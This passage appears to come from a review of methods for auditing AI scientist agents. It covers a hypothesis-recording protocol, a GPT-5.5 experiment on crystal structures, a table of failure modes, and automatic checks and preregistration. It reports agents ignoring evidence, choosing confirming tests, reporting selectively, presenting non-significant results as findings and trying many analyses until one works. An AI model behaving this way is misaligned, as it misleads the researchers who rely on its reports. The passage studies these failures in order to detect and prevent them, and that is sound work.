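Agents that do run experiments often fail to learn from the results. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, cite an analysis in which agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only about a quarter of cases. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, published in July 2026, requires an agent to record its hypotheses.

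For each hypothesis, the agent records a testable prediction and its estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is true. It can add entries to the record but cannot alter or delete them. To change the probability, it must attach evidence and, for computations and analyses, certify that the method was suitable and the result valid. It can mark a hypothesis "supported" only if the probability is at least 0.8 and "refuted" only if it is at most 0.2. It shelves hypotheses that it cannot test further, and must give a reason.

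The protocol fixes the prediction and these thresholds, but it does not require each test to specify a result that would refute the hypothesis. The agent chooses the new probability after seeing the evidence, so it could lower its estimate only from 0.75 to 0.70 after a failed prediction.

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave an agent running GPT-5.5 three questions about which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favors, and why. The agent proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses per question and reached a verdict on each or shelved it. On one question, they compared this agent with an ordinary planning agent, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief, partly because only the first agent had a tool for doing so.

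The agent gave up some plausible ideas. One explanation, based on a textbook electronic effect, fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and a revised version fell from 0.58 to 0.18. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as "supported". Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that these hypotheses may have deserved their high starting values, or that the agent may not have tested them severely enough. The second possibility would fit the tendency of many models to choose confirming tests in rule-discovery games. Hypotheses that merged earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support.

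The agent checked its final rules by predicting structures for compounds it had not yet examined, which is better evidence than its own probabilities. However, the study included no hypotheses known to be false, so it did not measure a false discovery rate. The agent also certified its own evidence, a step Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing with automatic checks or an independent auditor.

### What such a record can prevent

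A record made before the test would prevent some of the failures described above and only expose others.

| Failure | Effect of the record |
|---|---|
| Changing the prediction to fit the result | Prevents it, if nobody has already tried the test |
| Answering "uncertain" whatever the result | Prevents it, if the record fixes a verdict for each result |
| Reporting only the successful tests | Exposes it |
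| Rewording a claim until it passes | Exposes it, if every version is in the record |
| Using a weak or invalid test | Exposes it to a reader who knows the subject |
| Sharing a mistake with the proposer | Exposes it only to someone who does not share the mistake |

In the AIGS example, a record would have shown that the agent's final "discovery" came after the results and still needed its own test.

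Automatic checks can prevent some of these problems rather than only expose them. In *OmniScientist* (2026), a program checks an agent's work and sends it back if the work breaks a rule. Over 36 runs, two-thirds of the rejections were for selective use of results, typically because a draft presented a non-significant result as a finding. Only one rejection involved a number whose source the program could not confirm.

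The condition in the table's first row is hard to guarantee for AI agents. If the data or model already exists, an agent can try many versions of an analysis and register only the one that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) would require researchers to disclose their trial runs. For studies that use a language model as the measuring instrument, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not yet been released. For other studies, withholding the data until the agent has registered its test would be safer than relying on disclosure.

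Even an honest record does not show how often a false claim would pass the test. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) recommends measuring this with negative controls, which serve the same purpose as the non-regulating control genes described earlier. The controls have to go through the whole analysis, including any selection of results. Otherwise, false claims will seem less likely to pass than they are.
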